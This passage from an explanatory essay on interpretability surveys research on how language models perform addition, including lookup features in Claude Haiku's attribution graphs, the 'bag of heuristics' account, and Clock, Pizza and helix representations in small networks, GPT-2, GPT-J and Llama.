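In all three examples, the text contains the number with the 6 but no operand ending in 9. The model has to get the 9 from earlier rows or from what it has learned about the journal. This suggests that the feature responds to the quantities that need adding, whether or not the text contains them.

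Anyone interpreting these examples has some freedom in how to round the numbers. The last astronomical period lasts 38.89 minutes, which we have to round up to get 6 + 39 = 45. In the cost table, we have to round 8,970 up to 9 thousand but cut 26,880 down to 26 thousand to get 26 + 9 = 35, because rounding both up would give 36. The model may well treat the numbers this way, but we can't tell from the passages alone. It could also work out the cost without adding, since costs in this table are about 30 per cent of revenue.

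### The same sum inside a citation

The evidence from *Polymer* is better because Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph for it. Their prompt stops after "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", and the model completes the year with the single token "995". The last two digits again come from 36 + 59, but the 59 does not appear in the prompt.

Five features from the graphs of written sums reappear:

- "add _6" and "add near 36", which represent the volume number
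- "_6 + _9" and "near 36 + near 60", which are lookup features
- "sum ends in 95"

Two groups of journal features are also active, one representing journals founded around 1960 and the other representing journals founded in years ending in 0. They seem to play the same role as the features for a written 59 in "36+59=". Near the output, "say 99" and "say 995" features raise the scores of matching tokens.

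The founding year ends in 0, and adding 0 + 6 would give 1996, a year too late. The simplified graph has no feature for 1959 and no step that subtracts a year. Perhaps the subtraction is built into the weights, so that the feature for founding years ending in 0 directly promotes the lookup feature for a 9. The size path would need no correction, because 59 and 60 are both "near 60".

### Changing 1995 to 1998

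A model could also complete this citation by recalling that volume 36 of *Polymer* is from 1995. To test whether the lookup feature matters, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model. They first suppressed "_6 + _9" by setting it to −2 times its normal activation. In another run, they set it to −1 times normal and turned on "_9 + _9". Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should then end in 8.

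| Completion | No change | "_6 + _9" suppressed | "_9 + _9" in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 992 | – | 2.3% | – |
| 993 | 0.1% | 22.2% | 2.2% |
| 994 | 0.4% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 995 | 98.6% | – | 18.2% |
| 996 | 0.1% | – | 0.7% |
| 997 | 0.1% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| 998 | 0.1% | 8.5% | 66.6% |
| 999 | – | 1.8% | – |

The table shows the six most likely completions in each run, and a dash means that a number was not among them. Suppressing the feature made 995 very unlikely, so the model was not simply recalling the date by a separate route. But more than half of the probability went to 997, and the graph does not show why. Disturbing any important feature strongly enough might also have made the model get the year wrong.

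The replacement is a more demanding test because the graph predicts a specific wrong answer, 998. The model gave that answer a probability of 66.6 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent when the researchers only suppressed "_6 + _9". The remaining 18.2 per cent for 995 could mean that the replacement was too weak to override everything else, or that some information about the year reaches the output in another way.

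In the citation, the lookup feature "_6 + _9" had a weak direct effect on the token scores. Suppressing it changed the answer mainly because the sum and output features that depend on it also lost their activity. The lookup feature therefore plays a similar role in the citation and the written sum, as an intermediate step towards "sum ends in 95".

We can learn less about the size path from these runs. Every likely completion is a year in the 1990s, as we would expect if "near 36 + near 60" still worked. But the graph also contains features that promote recent years in general, and a citation whose year starts with 1 is quite likely to be from the 1990s anyway. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to replace the size features too and check whether the decade changed.

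### When the sum is only a step

In the examples so far, the model writes the result of the addition next. Many calculations use that result only as an intermediate step, so a model that always wrote it down would get them wrong. Lindsey and colleagues studied this with the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the start of a line of Python that checks whether two values are equal. Haiku correctly completes it with 27. This prompt does contain a written sum, but its total, 9, is only needed for the multiplication.

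In the graph, a "4 + 5" lookup feature directly raises the score of "9", which would be the wrong answer here, and also activates features that pass the 9 on to the multiplication. A "3 × 9" lookup feature then raises the score of "27", with help from features for "multiply by 3" and for multiples of 9.

A group of "expression type" features distinguishes the two roles. They are active when a sum is about to be multiplied by something else. They help activate both lookup features and also activate a feature for 9 as an intermediate result. With "4 + 5 =" alone, these features should be inactive, and the push towards 9 would give the right answer.

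It is less clear what stops the model from writing 9. The intermediate-result feature lowers the score of "9" more than that of any other token, so it could cancel the push towards 9, but this influence is rather weak in the graph. The strongest negative influences on "9" come from error nodes, which nobody can interpret, so Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the suppression matters in the original model. The push towards 27 might simply be stronger than the push towards 9.

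The paper describes no intervention on this prompt, so the graph is the only evidence for this account. Interventions could test it. If it is correct, replacing the feature for "4 + 5" with one for "4 + 4" should change the answer to 24, and suppressing the expression-type features should make 9 more likely.

### How strong is the evidence for reuse?

Lindsey and colleagues found the examples by starting with texts in which the feature was active and then looking for a reason. They don't report how often the search failed, or how often the feature stays inactive when a text requires adding a 6 and a 9. Both rates matter because a page full of numbers contains many 6s and 9s, so some explanations will fit by chance. They call their case studies a biased sample and say attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

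The operand plot that earlier distinguished "_6 + _9" from "sum ends in 5" covers only written sums, so a similar confusion is still possible in ordinary text. There, a feature for any number that is about to end in 5 could fit the same three examples.

The *Polymer* passage also cites volume 1 of *Tissue Engineering*, from 1995, which allows a useful comparison. The year before that journal's first volume was 1994, so the last digits to add are 4 and 1. If the feature requires a 6 and a 9, it should be inactive just before this date in the text, even though the year is the same. Lindsey and colleagues don't discuss the comparison.

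The researchers tested one of the four prompts causally, and it uses the same two operands as their main example. Prompts about other volumes of *Polymer* would make the test broader. Volumes 16 and 26, from 1975 and 1985, should activate "_6 + _9" again but with different size features, while volume 37 should activate a "_7 + _9" feature instead.

The evidence for the sum features is weaker. "Sum ends in 95" appears in the citation graph and stops being active when "_6 + _9" is suppressed, so it seems to work outside written sums. But Lindsey and colleagues don't report suppressing or replacing it directly in the citation, and they don't show a varied set of texts where it is active. "Sum ends in 5" and "sum near 92" are not among the five features that reappear, though the simplified graph may have left them out. The best evidence of use across different kinds of text is therefore for a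 lookup feature, which covers only a fiftieth of the operand plot.

Work on other models has not yet filled these gaps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of addition feature among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including a neuron for the last digit of the sum. All 10,000 of its test prompts are written sums, so the result supports the classification of the features but does not show whether they are used in other texts.

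A large-scale search for reuse would require reliable labels for many features, and automatic labelling is not yet good enough. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a method for grouping and naming the features in a graph, and tests it on about 200 addition prompts. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups were given names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to visible characters or general number contexts, such as "plus sign" and "year digits". The groups still scored well on automated measures of interpretability, so a good score does not guarantee that a label describes what a feature does in a calculation. A feature that helps to add volume numbers to years could easily end up in a group named "year digits".

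Selection may make reuse look more common than it is, but the transcoder can also hide reuse by splitting one mechanism into several features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the generality they found as a lower bound. They also suggest that this reuse emerged as models grew. They compared Haiku with a smaller model and found more sharing of features between languages in Haiku, but they report no such comparison for addition outside written sums.

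### How does the model select what to add?

Before a lookup feature can help, the model has to identify that a text requires addition and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave explaining this step to future work. In the citation, the model has to use 36 and ignore the page number, 837. Their graph freezes attention, so it can't show how the model selects 36.

Written sums contain more obvious cues than citations do. Many of the features active on them represent only that the text involves mathematics or numbers, and many others raise the scores of number tokens in general. A citation has no plus sign or equals sign, so something else must activate "add _6". This might happen as in the Python example, where expression-type features respond to a kind of text and make particular lookup features more active. The journal features might do something similar in addition to supplying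 the founding year, but nobody has tested this.

*Assign and Add* (2026) examines a much simpler network, a small transformer that performs modular addition, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock. Some prompts give both operands as numbers, and others first assign a number to a variable and then use the variable in the sum. Just before the last MLP, the network's internal vectors were much more similar for prompts with the same underlying sum than for randomly paired prompts. Attention apparently selects the operands in a separate step, and the same MLP then adds them in both cases.

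If Haiku divides the work in this way, its lookup features only need to receive a 6 and a 9 in the right form, and don't need to recognise citations or cost tables. But the small network's prompt contains the value of every variable. The *Polymer* citation doesn't contain 1959, so Haiku has to supply that operand from what it learned in training.

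## Is addition in language models a bag of heuristics?

The "_6 + _9" features in Haiku are small rules that each help with some sums. In 2024, before Anthropic published its graphs, Nikankin and colleagues proposed that models do arithmetic almost entirely with small rules. In their study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, they argue that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or stored answers. A heuristic here is a simple rule that links a numerical pattern to answers that fit it. For example, one rule raises the scores of the numbers from 150 to 180 when the result lies in that range.

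Calling the rules a "bag" also implies that they work side by side, in no particular order. The evidence that language models add using simple rules is considerably stronger than the evidence that their order doesn't matter.

### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare problems such as "226-68=", with operands from 0 to 300 and any of the four basic operators. To find out how a model gets answers right, they identified its circuit using problems it answers correctly. Most of their detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, and they report similar results for the other three models.

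They began by patching one component at a time, for example by inserting its activation from 21+17 while the model worked on 226−68, whose answer is 158. If the component matters for the answer, 158 should become less likely or 38 more likely. They averaged the two relative changes in probability:

effect = ½ × (rise in P(38) ÷ old P(38) + fall in P(158) ÷ new P(158))

If P(38) rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and P(158) falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is ½ × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25.

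The resulting circuit consists of the MLPs and a few attention heads. Six heads are enough for addition. Three heads are used for all four operators, and each copies one token (the first operand, the operator or the second operand) to the last position. The circuit worked just as well when the researchers stopped earlier tokens from passing information to the positions these heads copy from. Llama 3 8B therefore does not seem to start combining the operands before "=".

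To check how much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains, they replaced the activations of all other components with averages over many problems. They then divided the score of the correct token by the highest score of any token, which gives 1 when the model is right. Faithfulness places this ratio on a scale between a model with every component averaged and the intact model:

faithfulness = (circuit − all averaged) ÷ (intact − all averaged)

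The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operators. Faithfulness is a ratio, and any value below 1 means that a wrong token had the highest score, so an average of 0.96 does not mean that the circuit got 96 per cent of the answers right.

Finally, they patched individual neurons in the second half of the model, where the answer forms, and found the 200 or so per layer that are enough for correct answers. Over 16 layers, that gives about 3,200 important neurons for each operator.

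### Direct and indirect heuristics in 226 − 68

For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues drew an operand plot and looked at which number tokens the neuron's output vector promotes. They call a neuron a direct heuristic if its activation depends on both operands and its output vector promotes suitable answers. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is strongly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range, including 158.

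An indirect heuristic depends on only one operand. For example, a neuron might be active whenever the first number is even, as 226 is. This alone does not narrow down the answer, because the result also depends on whether the second number is even or odd. The output vectors of such neurons often carry information for later layers instead of promoting particular answers. A later neuron could combine "226 is even" with "68 is even" and promote even results.

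Even direct heuristics have to be combined to produce a single answer, as the last digit and the rough size are in Haiku. A neuron that promotes numbers from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. If a second neuron promotes every number ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both rules. A third neuron that promotes numbers from 140 to 160 would leave only 158.

### Sorting 3,200 neurons into types

After looking through many plots, the researchers defined several types of heuristic. Range heuristics respond when an operand or result falls within an interval. Modulo heuristics respond to the remainder when an operand or result is divided by a number such as 2 or 7. Pattern heuristics respond to certain digits. For example, the pattern "1.2" matches every number with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place. Another type responds when the two operands are identical. The last type, which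 applies only to division, covers neurons that promote between two and four unrelated results.

A program then compared every important neuron with every heuristic. If a heuristic applies to 1,000 problems, the program finds the 1,000 problems on which the neuron is most active. The neuron matches if the heuristic applies to at least 600 of them, an overlap of 0.6. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplies each activation by the score that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. A neuron can match several heuristics, and 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one.

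The threshold of 0.6 is stricter for narrow heuristics than for broad ones. "Result ends in 5" applies to about a tenth of all sums, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with it by about 10 per cent. "First number is even" applies to half of all problems, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with it by about 50 per cent, and a weak preference for even numbers could be enough for a match.

The multiplication can also make a neuron look more selective than it is. All addition problems on one diagonal of the operand plot have the same answer, so the output vector gives them all the same score. A neuron that was equally active on every sum, but promoted only numbers from 150 to 180, would therefore produce a diagonal band. The product is a good measure of how much a neuron helps with each answer, but it doesn't show what the neuron detects. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a more general limitation,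 that they chose the types from patterns people can recognise.

### Removing the heuristics

If these labels are right, removing a heuristic should mainly harm the problems it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues set all of a heuristic's neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that meet its condition and 100 that don't. For most heuristics, accuracy fell further on the problems that meet the condition. The average drop was 29 per cent, from an initial accuracy of 95 per cent.

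They give two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons are inactive on problems where they should be active, and each problem depends on several heuristics, so the others can make up for a missing one. So in another experiment, they took one problem at a time and removed neurons from all the heuristics that apply to it. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from heuristics that don't apply. This experiment is their best evidence, because they could predict which neurons a problem needs using only its operands and result.

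They also studied how the heuristics develop, using checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The final heuristics emerged gradually between step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and step 143,000, the last. In each earlier checkpoint, the heuristic neurons that were also in the final set accounted for, on average, 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution to performance. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint.

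The heuristics therefore don't seem to have replaced an earlier mechanism that also worked well, although we can't tell from these results what the model did before step 23,000. We would expect gradual growth from independent rules, because each one can help a little by itself. But a chain of steps can also improve gradually, for example if its estimates of size become more precise.

### Which heuristics match Haiku's features?

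Ameisen and colleagues say their results broadly agree with the bag of heuristics account. They equate neurons that respond to an operand with add features, and neurons that respond to the result with sum features. Lookup features are new in their account.

| Heuristic type | Example | Closest feature in Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Operand range, modulo or pattern | The second number ends in 9 | Add feature |
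| Result range, modulo or pattern | The result is between 150 and 180 | Sum feature |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are 36 | A special case of a lookup condition |
| No matching type | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Lookup feature |

These models could still have lookup neurons despite the missing type. Some could be among the 9 per cent of neurons that matched nothing, and others may have the wrong label. On a 100-by-100 grid, a neuron for "first number ends in 6, second ends in 9" should be strongly active in only 100 cells. The test for "first number ends in 6" uses the neuron's top 1,000 cells, so the other 900 are problems on which it is barely active. If its activity on those problems is slightly higher when the first number ends in 6, the program will label the neuron an operand heuristic.

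The parallelogram constraint is another reason to expect an intermediate step, especially in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, whose MLPs have no gates. Unless normalisation or attention combines the operands, the result neurons in these models must depend on earlier neurons that respond to both.

Haiku's graph also shows an order, from add features to lookup features to sum features, that a list of heuristic types leaves out. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations can't reveal such an order because they remove neurons from many layers at once, which would lower accuracy whether the neurons work in parallel or in a chain.

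### How loose is the bag?

Indirect heuristics already imply some order, because they affect the answer mainly through later neurons. "Bag" better describes the last step, in which many contributions to the token scores add up and their order doesn't matter. Haiku's circuit has this step too. Ameisen and colleagues describe "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program", but stress that the heuristics build on one another.

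Another argument for a loose collection is that the operators use different neurons. Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it. This seems too high, because they find an average overlap of 54 per cent between two operators, measured as the number of neurons both use divided by the number that at least one uses. With 3,200 neurons each, two operators would share about 2,240, or 70 per cent of each list, so at most about 30 per cent of an operator's neurons could be unique to it. The 45 per cent probably refers to the combined list for two operators, of which 46 per cent appears on only one of the lists.

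By chance, the lists would barely overlap, because each contains only about 1.5 per cent of the neurons in a layer. The four operators therefore share many neurons. Even if they shared none, addition could still be a single procedure, just as the school method for addition is a single procedure although it differs from the method for long division.

Later work on Llama models suggests that the rules for addition are organised. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* credits Nikankin and colleagues with finding the same features first, and then measures how well single neurons separate sums by their last digit. A neuron's score for a digit is the probability that it contributes more to the output on a random addition problem whose answer ends in that digit than on one whose answer does not. A neuron unrelated to the digit would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score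 1. For each of the ten digits, the paper reports at least one neuron with a score above 0.93.

As a check, the same search also covered neurons that detect other remainders of the sum. For remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Only one neuron stood out for division by 2 and one for division by 5. The numerical rules that matter here fit the decimal system, whereas an arbitrary assortment might well include some for multiples of 3 or 7. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may respond to the approximate size of the sum instead, as in Haiku's size path.

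Some neurons also seem to belong to a shared periodic pattern. In the same results, one neuron in layer 20 detects sums ending in 6 or 7, and another in layer 19 detects sums ending in 8 or 9. We would expect a neuron to detect neighbouring final digits like these if its activity rose and fell smoothly over a cycle of ten.

Feucht and colleagues found a clearer case in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where 28 neurons form separate clusters. The neurons in each cluster together compute where the sum falls in a different cycle, such as one that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, although a single neuron might look like one more heuristic in an operand plot. Goodfire, a company involved in the study, calls these neurons a "general-purpose addition module" in its article *a geometric calculator*.

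The neurons also seem less tied to one notation than memorised patterns might be. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied Nikankin and colleagues' classification to three Llama 3 models and found that many heuristic neurons for written sums also work in word problems and Python code.

### What would count as an algorithm?

In computer science, any finite list of exact steps is an algorithm, even one that only looks up answers in a table. By that definition, every model that adds uses an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues mean something stricter, a "single, cohesive algorithm" that is robust and extends to new problems. A circuit can meet some of these conditions but not others.

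The circuit for 36+59 in Haiku is fairly cohesive because its two paths complement each other, so its heuristics can be seen as parts of one method. Nikankin and colleagues treat the models' mistakes as evidence against an algorithm, since a true algorithm should always work. But mistakes could also come from a sound method with imprecise parts, as they may in the 18-layer model.

How widely each rule holds also matters. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes heuristics that are valid in a narrow set of situations from those valid in a wide one, and only the wide ones make a system robust. One of its examples is a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another by checking whether they share words. This rule fails for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The rule that a 6 and a 9 in the units place give a sum ending in 5 is simple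 and covers few sums, but it holds for whole numbers of any size. The size estimates, however, are approximate and may work only for numbers like those in the training data.

A method can also be systematic but unreliable. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that when models write a longer sum from left to right, they appear to look only one digit ahead for a carry. This is not enough to determine the first digit of 147+256, because the tens add up to 9, so the hundreds digit is 3 or 4 depending on whether the units produce a carry.

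Haiku's circuit differs most from a school algorithm in how it would extend to larger numbers. Column addition uses the same small table at every digit, so it works for numbers of any length. Haiku's last-digit features could stay the same for larger numbers, but its size path has a separate feature for each range, such as "near 36 + near 60". As far as the graph shows, that path would need more such features to estimate larger sums.

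## Do models add by turning numbers on circles?

The activity of some addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers as the sum grows. This fits a third account of addition, in which a model places numbers around circles and adds them by adding their angles. We do something similar when we work out that five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The idea comes from networks far smaller than a language model, where the evidence for it is still strongest.

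### The Clock algorithm in a small network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112. Totals wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised those pairs, then began to answer the others correctly thousands of training steps later.

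By then it had learned a method. It turns each number n into an angle of 360° × kn/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. Researchers call such a pair a Fourier feature. The network then combines two angles x and y using the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Every term multiplies a value from one operand by a value from the other. A unit that only adds its inputs can't compute these products in one step, for the same reason it can't produce a clean sum feature.

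Finally, the network gives each candidate answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the total. The right answer gets 1, the highest possible score, but on a single circle other candidates can come very close. With k = 14, a candidate 8 above the right answer gets 0.998, because eight steps almost complete a full turn, but with k = 35 it gets −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five values of k, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

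Scores of this form explain 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output. Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies, each corresponding to one value of k, from the output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network's error much larger, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70 per cent.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained similar networks, with totals that wrap around at 59, and found that some of them take the point halfway between the two numbers on the circles instead of adding their angles.

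On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints for 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both lie in the direction of 4. 10 + 10 also gives 8, but its midpoint is at 10, on the opposite side. All pairs that add up to 8 have midpoints on the line through 4 and 10, so a network can find the answer by finding the line. The lines for different answers divide the circle into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm. Both ends of a line stand for the same answer, so the network needs an absolute value to remove the sign. Two ordinary neurons can compute an absolute value, whereas the Clock algorithm needs multiplication.

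The method fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. If w is the angle between n and n + 1, the two methods give a candidate c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on the distance between the operands, so researchers can tell the two methods apart. In a network whose attention Zhong and colleagues held fixed, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The network makes up for the weak spots by using several circles, and it answered 33 per cent of problems correctly with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

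A network with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock. Networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. The numbers formed nearly perfect circles with both methods, so it was impossible to tell from the circles alone which method a network used.

Circles are not necessary either. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of the networks with two to four layers. Many of the others also solved the task perfectly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions, which would make Clock and Pizza two ways of carrying it out.

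### Size and remainders in GPT-2

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model also has to work out how large the total is. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied this in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with each number up to 260, until it answered 99.7 per cent of new questions correctly.

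They then treated the scores of the number tokens as a wave along the number line and split it into components with different periods. A component with a long period, or low frequency, rises and falls slowly, so it can favour numbers near 108. A component with period 2 can favour all even numbers. The strongest high-frequency components, which here means those with periods of about 10 or less, had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

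Zhou and colleagues tested what each range contributes by filtering it out of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs or both. The table shows the accuracy after filtering.

| Filtered outputs | Without low frequencies | Without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

As expected, removing low frequencies from the MLPs put the answers off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but left their last digits right. When high frequencies were removed from attention, the answers were off by less than 6. Haiku's circuit divides the work between low and high frequencies in the same way. In the first result, the model loses the size of the total but keeps the last digit, which is a kind of evidence missing for Haiku.

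Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum and that attention mainly computes its remainders. The claim about attention seems to conflict with the experiments in which attention only delivers the operands. But filtering can't show whether attention computed a remainder or passed on one that an MLP had computed earlier. Filtering may also remove digits of the operands that later layers need.

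The short-period components seem to come from training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, it did not develop them. Its accuracy was only 94.4 per cent, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained the same way reached 54 per cent, but it reached 100 per cent when they gave it the number vectors of a model trained on text and kept those vectors fixed.

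### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock algorithm in three language models that had been given no extra training. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues describe GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, among other models, as using a bag of heuristics.

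Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that these models represent a number by its size together with its position on several circles. A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a corkscrew. With more circles they call it a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The brackets contain nine values, and the matrix C turns them into a vector in the residual stream. The researchers chose 2, 5 and 10 because these periods stand out in GPT-J's number vectors, and 100 partly because we write numbers in base ten. The signal at period 2 appears in an analysis of 360 numbers and disappears with 361, but later experiments suggest that the model does use it.

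To add 36 and 59 on these circles, we give each number n an angle of 360° × n/T and drop any full turns.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough to identify any total below 100 if the model could read it precisely. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, compared with 36° at period 10 and 180° at period 2, so the shorter periods can correct small errors. The model needs the straight part of the helix to tell 95 from 195, because adding 100 makes a whole number of turns on each of the four circles.

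We can score candidates as the small network does, by adding up the cosines of the remaining angles. With equal weights for the four circles, the correct answer, 95, scores 4, while 94 scores 1.12 and 85 scores 3.81. The highest-scoring wrong answers are therefore ten away from the right one, and adjacent numbers score much lower. These scores are idealised, since the neurons in GPT-J promote answers in periodic patterns more complicated than simple waves.

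A model could instead add numbers by their positions on a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this would require too much precision. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. But adding positions on this line gave the right answer for less than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80 per cent right.

### Does the model use the helix?

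A good fit doesn't show that a model uses the helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching. For example, they could take the vector at 36 in 36+59 and insert its helix approximation in place of the vector at 21 in 21+59. If the helix contains the information needed for the addition, the model's score for the answer 95 should rise.

They compared inserting the helix fit with inserting the full vector or one of three other approximations. The circle fit leaves out the straight part of the helix. PCA, or principal component analysis, keeps the nine directions along which the vectors vary most, whatever their meaning. The polynomial fit uses powers of the number. The table gives the average rise in the correct answer's score at GPT-J's best layer for each method.

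| Task | Full vector | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 per cent of the effect of the full vector and beats PCA, a demanding comparison because PCA can use any directions. The circles do nearly as well without the straight part. Size may still matter, because operands from 0 to 99 go around the period-100 circle only once, so each has its own place on it.

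Two further checks make it unlikely that the formula is so flexible that it would fit any data. The helix still beat PCA on numbers the researchers had left out of the fit, and it lost its effect when they fitted it to numbers in scrambled order. Removing the helix directions from GPT-J also harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

The helix does worse than PCA on three of the tasks: division, multiplication and finding x. The result for finding x is revealing because the model only has to repeat a, a number it has already seen. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number vectors may have further structure that other tasks need. They claim that the helix is enough to explain how the operands enter an addition.

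### The four steps in GPT-J

For the rest of the computation they concentrate on GPT-J, whose simple MLPs make its neurons easier to interpret. They describe four steps:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the total, with some help from attention.
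4. MLPs 19 to 27, together with a few heads, turn that helix into scores for the answer tokens.

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, but 20 of them account for about 84 per cent of the heads' combined effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark divided these 20 into three groups. Eleven attend to the operands and pass on their helices, mostly for later MLPs to use. Five attend to the last token and pass a helix for the total straight to the output. The other four handle both kinds of information. When they restricted each head to its assigned role, the 20 heads kept almost 80 per cent of their effect. Only the four mixed heads could help build the helix for the total, which leaves most of that work to the MLPs.

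The five late heads also suggest an explanation for Zhou and colleagues' result. These heads mostly pass on what earlier MLPs have computed. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, filtering attention would make its last digits less accurate even though the MLPs compute them.

The MLPs also seem to work in two stages. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for the total fits their outputs better and better, and those outputs mainly affect later components. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and the MLPs affect the answer scores more directly.

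When the researchers replaced all but 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1 per cent, with their average values, the model still answered 80 per cent of prompts correctly. They modelled the input of each remaining neuron as a combination of waves in a, b and a + b, with the four periods of the helix, plus linear terms. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance. Neurons in the earlier MLPs depend mostly on the waves in a and b, and those in the later MLPs mostly on the waves in a + b.

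### The missing step

The evidence covers the third step's inputs and outputs, but not how the MLPs turn one into the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the same identities as the small network, but say they could not isolate this computation.

This gap is serious because the addition happens in the third step. They take the helix for the total as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. But any method of addition could produce such a helix if the model then represents the total the same way it represents other numbers. For example, a set of lookup features could produce it if each wrote out the right position on the circles for its pair of operands. The helix is therefore stronger evidence of how GPT-J represents numbers than of whether it adds them by rotation.

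The Clock identities also require multiplication, which GPT-J's ungated MLPs can't do directly. They would have to approximate it, perhaps with something like the absolute values used in the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues' formula provides a way to test for this. At period 10, a Pizza-like method should give a weak signal when the operands' last digits differ by 5, as in 31 + 46, and a strong one when they are equal, as in 31 + 41. A true Clock's signal should be equally strong in both cases.

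In Llama 3.1 8B, a helix for the total had less effect on the answer than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs allow additional methods. They also say the Clock could be one of several methods working together in one model.

### Why do so many models have periodic numbers?

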